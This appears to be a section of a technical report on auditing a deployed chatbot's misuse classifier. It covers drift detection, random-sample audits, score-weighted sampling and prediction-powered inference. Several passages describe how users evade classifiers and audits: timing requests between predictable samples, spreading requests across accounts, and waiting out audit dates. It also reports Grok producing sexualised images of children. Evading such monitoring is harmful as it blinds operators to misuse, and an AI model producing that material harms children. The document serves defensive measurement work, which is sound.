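Rejectron is impractical for large models. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, point out that it handles only two classes, has no safeguard against overfitting and needs enormous training sets. To prioritize agreement on source data, it repeats each source input more times than there are source inputs, so 10,000 inputs become more than 100 million. Ginsberg et al. get the same priority by giving each disagreement so little weight that all of them together count for less than one source input.

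Their system, Detectron, is the disagreement-based drift alarm that Marchant and colleagues later tested on heart-disease data. An operator could run it today, but it has the weaknesses described earlier and gives no upper bound on the error rate.

The operator can also use the simplified method from the letter experiment. This means training a model to distinguish labelled source conversations from this week's traffic, then sending reviewers the conversations it most clearly identifies as new. The operator can measure how many false abstentions each threshold causes on source conversations kept out of training, and choose a threshold that fits the reviewers' capacity.

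In the running example, this would probably work for phrasing C, which never occurs in the source data, if the model learned to recognise it from 164 examples. It would not work for phrasing B, because innocent users also write it. Phrasing B grew from 500 to 644 conversations a week, so a model trained on one week from before the increase and one from after would give a conversation in that phrasing only a 56% chance of being new. A threshold low enough to catch phrasing B would also send much of the ordinary traffic to reviewers.

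The strongest guarantee applies when the operator chooses where to abstain after seeing the inputs, but a chat service has to answer within seconds. It can apply last week's abstention rule to this week's conversations, but the theorem for future inputs assumes that they come from the same distribution as last week's. Users who have noticed which requests go to review will have changed what they send, which breaks that assumption. Running the method on each day's conversations at the end of the day avoids this problem and can still identify accounts to investigate, but the service will already have sent the harmful answers.

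## Audits that label a random sample

In a random-sample audit, the operator draws conversations at random from recent traffic, has reviewers label them and uses the results to estimate the classifier's error on all of that traffic. The operator doesn't have to assume that anything has stayed the same since training. Adversaries choose what the conversations contain, but they can't influence which ones reviewers read.

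Suppose that N conversations have passed the classifier by the end of a week and that M of them are harmful. M is unknown but fixed, however the harmful requests came about. If the operator draws n conversations and every possible set of n is equally likely, the chance of finding exactly k misses is

P(k) = C(M, k) · C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula contains nothing about wording, scores or motives. Two weeks with the same number of misses give the same distribution of audit results, even if the misses were accidental in one week and deliberate in the other. A confidence interval that works for natural shifts therefore works just as well for adversarially chosen ones.

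### What the audit requires

The operator has to keep the draw secret. If the operator read every twentieth conversation, users who worked this out would send their harmful requests in between. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (2019) shows that an adversary can also make the sample unrepresentative if the sampler decides on each item as it arrives and the adversary sees the decision. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) describes the attack for a stream of numbers. The adversary always submits a number larger than every number sampled so far and smaller than every number not sampled, so the final sample contains only the smallest numbers in the stream.

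That attack ruins an estimate of the median. A count of harmful conversations is less vulnerable, because each new conversation still has the same chance of being selected. The operator can avoid the problem by drawing the sample after the week ends.

The labels also have to be correct, since the audit counts whatever reviewers call harmful. The result applies only to the period the operator sampled, so this week's sample does not bound M for next week's traffic.

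### One week's audit in numbers

After one week of copying, 98,937 conversations pass the invented classifier, and about 135 of them are harmful. A random sample of 5,000 contains about 7 harmful ones on average. If the operator finds 7, the estimate is 7 × 98,937 / 5,000, or about 139 misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 56 to 285.

The interval is wide, but it excludes both the 7 misses estimated by the prevalence correction and the 24 estimated from average confidence. If reviewers also read all 1,063 flagged conversations and find the 65 harmful ones, the operator can put the miss rate between 46% and 81%. A typical audit in the first week would have found one miss, putting the miss rate between 0.3% and 38%. The two ranges do not overlap, so the operator can tell that the classifier has become worse.

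An audit that finds no misses gives an upper limit of about 59 misses, because with more than that, the sample would contain none less than 5% of the time. With 135 misses, only about one sample in a thousand would contain none. The limit of 59 still allows a high miss rate. Even in the first week, when the classifier caught 180 harmful requests, 59 misses would have meant a miss rate of 25%.

Precision depends mainly on how many misses turn up in the sample. If p is the share of passed conversations that are harmful, a 95% interval of plus or minus a fraction r of the true value takes about

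n = 1.96² / (r² · p)

labels. The table applies this to a service with so much traffic that the sample is only a small part of it.

| Harmful share of passed conversations | Labels for ±50% | Labels for ±20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,600 |
| 0.14% (the example after copying) | 11,000 | 70,000 |
| 0.02% (the example's first week) | 76,000 | 470,000 |
| 0.001% | 1.5 million | 9.6 million |

The hypothetical service is too small for some of these samples. To measure its first-week misses to within 20%, reviewers would need to read more than four-fifths of everything the classifier passed. For the rarest and most serious kinds of misuse, simple random sampling can usually give only an upper limit on misses.

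### Using scores to choose what to read

Label-free scores can make an audit cheaper if they affect only how likely each conversation is to enter the sample. Let π<sub>i</sub> be the probability of drawing conversation i, which the operator sets and records before the draw, and let y<sub>i</sub> be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Then

estimated misses = Σ y<sub>i</sub> / π<sub>i</sub>, summed over the sampled conversations.

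A miss with a 50% chance of selection counts as 2 if it is sampled, and a miss with a 1% chance counts as 100. Either way, it adds 1 to the estimate on average. The selection probability can be anything except zero, because a conversation that can never be sampled can't add to the estimate.

In the running example, about 610 of the passed conversations use phrasing B. The classifier gives them a harm score of 3%, which is far too low to be useful for estimating the number of misses. But the score is still higher than for most other passed conversations, which makes it very good for locating misses. If the operator reads half of these 610 and uses the remaining 4,695 labels on everything else, the sample contains about 67 misses instead of 7.

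If items are drawn independently, the standard deviation of the estimate is the square root of Σ (1/π<sub>i</sub> − 1), summed over all misses. The table shows how this standard deviation depends on the scores, assuming for simplicity that all 135 misses have the same chance of selection.

| Scores of the 135 misses | Chance of selection | Misses expected in the sample | Standard deviation of the estimate |
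|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 5% | 7 | 50 |
| Higher than most | 50% | 67 | 12 |
| Lower than most | 1% | 1.4 | 116 |

The average estimate is 135 in every row, so evaders who get low scores don't bias the audit. But they make it much noisier. In the last row, about a quarter of all samples would contain no misses. Evaders can have this effect without knowing about the audit, because imitating ordinary requests also lowers their scores.

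A simple precaution is to choose half the conversations to be labeled with equal probability, without using the scores. Every conversation then has at least a 2.5% chance of selection, and the standard deviation cannot exceed about 72. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) instead set this share using estimates of where the model errs, allowing for errors in those estimates. With enough data and good error estimates, their method is never worse than equal-probability sampling. But adversaries can make past errors a poor guide to present ones, so a fixed share seems safer when auditing for misuse.

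In experiments, poor scores mainly reduced precision. Li and colleagues estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data with a deliberately undertrained model. Sampling by the model's uncertainty was less precise than equal-probability sampling, but its 90% intervals still contained the true value about 90% of the time. Dobi and colleagues simulated rare violations on a platform and made the risk scores progressively less informative. The intervals became 27% and then 63% wider, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. They also found that relying too heavily on the scores reduced precision even when the scores were good. Raising the scores to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

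The usual formulas for intervals can still fail when misses are rare. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that intervals on a dataset of rare events contained the true value much less often than they should have. The last row of the table suggests how this can happen. If the sample contains no misses, an interval based on the variation within the sample has zero width and puts the total number of misses at exactly zero. A method designed for small counts correctly shows that finding no misses at a 1% sampling rate is compatible with a total of up to about 300.

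### Prediction-powered inference

Scores can also enter the estimate itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a model's predictions for all inputs with a correction from a labelled sample. For an average, *PERRY* (2025) writes the estimator as

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x<sub>j</sub>) + (1/n) Σ (y<sub>i</sub> − f(x<sub>i</sub>)).

The first sum runs over all N inputs and the second over the n labelled ones, and f(x) is the predicted probability that a passed conversation is harmful. If the predictions are too low across all inputs, they are too low by the same amount, on average, in a random sample, so the second term cancels the error on average. This works for any f, however inaccurate, provided that f was not fitted to the labels used to correct it.

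In the running example, the scores predict 24 misses among all passed conversations and about 1.2 among the 5,000 in the sample. Reviewers find 7 in the sample. Scaling the difference of 5.8 up to all passed conversations adds about 115 misses, which brings the estimate to 139, the same as without the scores.

Adjusting the estimate narrows the interval only slightly here. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of labels saved is roughly R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. If the scores gave passed conversations in phrasing B their correct 22% chance of harm, the operator would save about a fifth of the labels. With the outdated score of 3%, the saving is about 6%. Rare events are hard to predict individually, so choosing which conversations to read helps far more in this example than adjusting the estimate afterwards.

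*PPI++* (2023) points out that inaccurate predictions can make the interval wider than it would be if they were ignored, so it estimates from the data how much weight to give them. Confident misses do little to widen the interval, because when f is close to zero for a miss, the correction counts it as one miss, as an ordinary audit would.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine predictions with unequal sampling by dividing each correction by that input's probability of selection. The variance of their estimate is

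(1/N) · ( Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f(X))² · (1/π(X) − 1) ] ).

A harmful request with a very low score is the worst case for this formula, because the prediction error is large where π is small. On ordinary data the combination can save many labels, over 80% in some experiments. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) warn that the method can be brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy, and propose learning a smoother sampling rule.

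The same approach can estimate a catch rate directly. In simulations, *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) found almost no bias in the estimated catch rate and false alarm rate with any of the several prediction models it used.

### Measurement at platforms and AI companies

Online platforms have audited random samples for years. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment commissioned by Google, describes how YouTube estimates the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. YouTube divides views into four groups by classifier score, plus a fifth for videos not yet scored, and sends thousands of randomly drawn views to human reviewers each day. It adjusts each group's sample size according to the violations found there in the previous 90 days. The estimate for the first quarter of 2021 was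 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points.

For a hypothetical day with 4,000 sampled views and a true rate of 0.2%, Barnett calculated a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. Simple random sampling would give about 0.071. Barnett also suggested that a 90-day window might be too long when violations change quickly. If violators moved into the low-score group, the sample sizes would take weeks to adjust, and the estimates would be less precise in the meantime.

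Pinterest's system, the best documented of the recent ones, has run daily for over a year and labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by its risk score. The system adds a small constant to the score so that every item with views can be selected. This method raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. Language models do most of the labelling, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Dobi and colleagues say that the system can typically detect week-to-week changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%.

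Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the following prevalence figures.

| Content | End of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |
| Violent and graphic, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Events in the world |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |

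Part of these changes could come from how Meta measures prevalence. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* announced that the company was starting to use AI to measure it and that its next reports would reflect this.

AI companies publish much less. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure distress, not misuse. They also seem to depend on a detector, since OpenAI describes a trade-off between finding more of the relevant conversations and flagging too many irrelevant ones.

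*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) is the closest published equivalent to a misuse audit. It estimates how often OpenAI's models gave undesirable answers in real use, using a language model to judge about 200,000 or more conversations per model. The categories include help with violent wrongdoing and biological risks. The published results compare these rates with estimates from public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat estimates were usually within a factor of about 11 of the real rates, which is useful for outsiders without access to private conversations but much too imprecise to show that a miss rate has risen from 10% to 68%.

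Outsiders can run an audit when the outputs are public. The chatbot Grok posts the images it makes on the social network X. The New York Times (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced over 11 days around New Year 2026. About 65% were sexualised, and 101 were sexualised images of children. The group estimated that there were more than 23,000 such images of children among a total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group used AI to help label the images, so labelling mistakes add further uncertainty.

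### Wrong labels

Reviewers' mistakes can easily cause more error than sampling does. If reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of benign conversations harmful, the 5,000 sampled conversations will contain about 5 false misses as well as the 7 real ones, which raises the estimate from 139 to 237. Dobi and colleagues can correct for this with the same formula that corrects prevalence for a classifier's errors, using error rates measured on a random part of the same sample. They normally report the uncorrected figure and correct it only when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when the labelling bias approaches the smallest change the system can detect. A chat service could also have a second person check all 12 apparent misses, which would take little time.

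Overlooked misses are harder to correct, because they are somewhere among the other 4,988 conversations. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful requests, the estimate falls to about 70 misses. Dobi and colleagues worry less about this error than about false alarms, because overlooked misses can lower the estimate by at most the share that reviewers overlook. That is reasonable when the share is small and stable, but it could be close to 100% when people design requests to look innocent.

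Language models used as reviewers may also miss the same cases as the classifier. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, individual models' catch rates ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. A majority vote of three models had a catch rate 5 points below the human reviewer's.

Reviewers have advantages over the deployed classifier. They can take their time, read the model's answer and look at the account's history. Users never learn what the reviewers decided, so they cannot practise evading them. Pinterest keeps these decisions secret by using the labels only for measurement, never to remove content. If a chat service banned everyone its audit caught, users would gradually learn what reviewers recognise, but ignoring a serious threat to get better statistics would be hard to defend.

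Reviewers who see only the text cannot correctly label some requests, such as the lock question that tenants and burglars word identically. They could mark these as undecided. If the sample contained 7 clear misses and 10 undecided conversations, the estimate would range from 139 misses, if all 10 were harmless, to 336, if all were harmful, before allowing for sampling error.

Definitions can change even when reviewers apply them perfectly. YouTube's violative view rate rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its gambling policy, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and procedures. To compare two periods, an operator should therefore have the same reviewers label conversations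 from both, in random order and with the dates hidden. Even expert reviewers may still disagree, as did the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, who agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Harm spread over several conversations

A sample of single conversations misses harm that appears only when someone reads several together. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. Suppose a user divides a harmful project into ten innocent-looking questions and asks each in its own conversation. A 5% random sample has about a 9% chance of including two or more of them, and even then a reviewer would have no particular reason to connect them.

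The operator can instead sample accounts and have reviewers read everything each sampled account sent that week. There is then a 5% chance that one reviewer sees all ten questions. Dobi and colleagues suggest a related two-stage design to estimate how many people encounter a violation, sampling users and then some of what each user saw.

Sampling accounts makes the estimate noisier when a few people cause most of the misses. If 27 users caused the 135 misses, five each, a 5% sample of accounts would include none of them a quarter of the time. Account sampling also fails if one person spreads the questions over ten accounts. The operator would first have to link the accounts, for instance by payment details or network address. The audit would then cover only the links the operator could find, and evaders have a strong incentive to hide them.

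### Privacy and gaps in the sample

Pinterest's reviewers look at content that other users have already seen, but a chat audit requires reading private conversations. Removing names and having a language model do the first reading both help protect privacy, although someone still has to check the model's labels. Sheahan and Carroll used conversations without identifying details and published only aggregate results.

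Privacy rules can also exclude part of the traffic from the audit. Suppose 10% of the invented service's passed conversations come from customers whose contracts forbid the operator to store or read them. The audit provides no information about these 9,894 conversations, and people planning misuse would probably prefer such an account if they could get one. Applying the audit's estimate to the whole service would again assume that audited and unaudited customers behave alike. The operator should instead report the estimate for the audited part alone and state how much traffic it leaves out.

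### Adaptation between audits

An audit accurately measures the past miss rate, but the rate can change quickly afterwards. In the running example, it rises from 10% to 67.6% in one week and to about 82% in the next. An operator who audits for one week each quarter could publish a figure that was correct for that week but is out of date by the time anyone reads it. If users know the audit dates, they can also wait until the audit is over before changing their behavior.

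Spreading the same labels over time helps with both problems. At 5,000 labels a week, reviewers would read about 714 passed conversations a day. The chance of finding three or more misses in a given three-day period would be only about 1% at the first week's miss rate, but 56% after copying. The operator would often notice the change within days, but would still need the full week's sample for even a rough estimate of its size.
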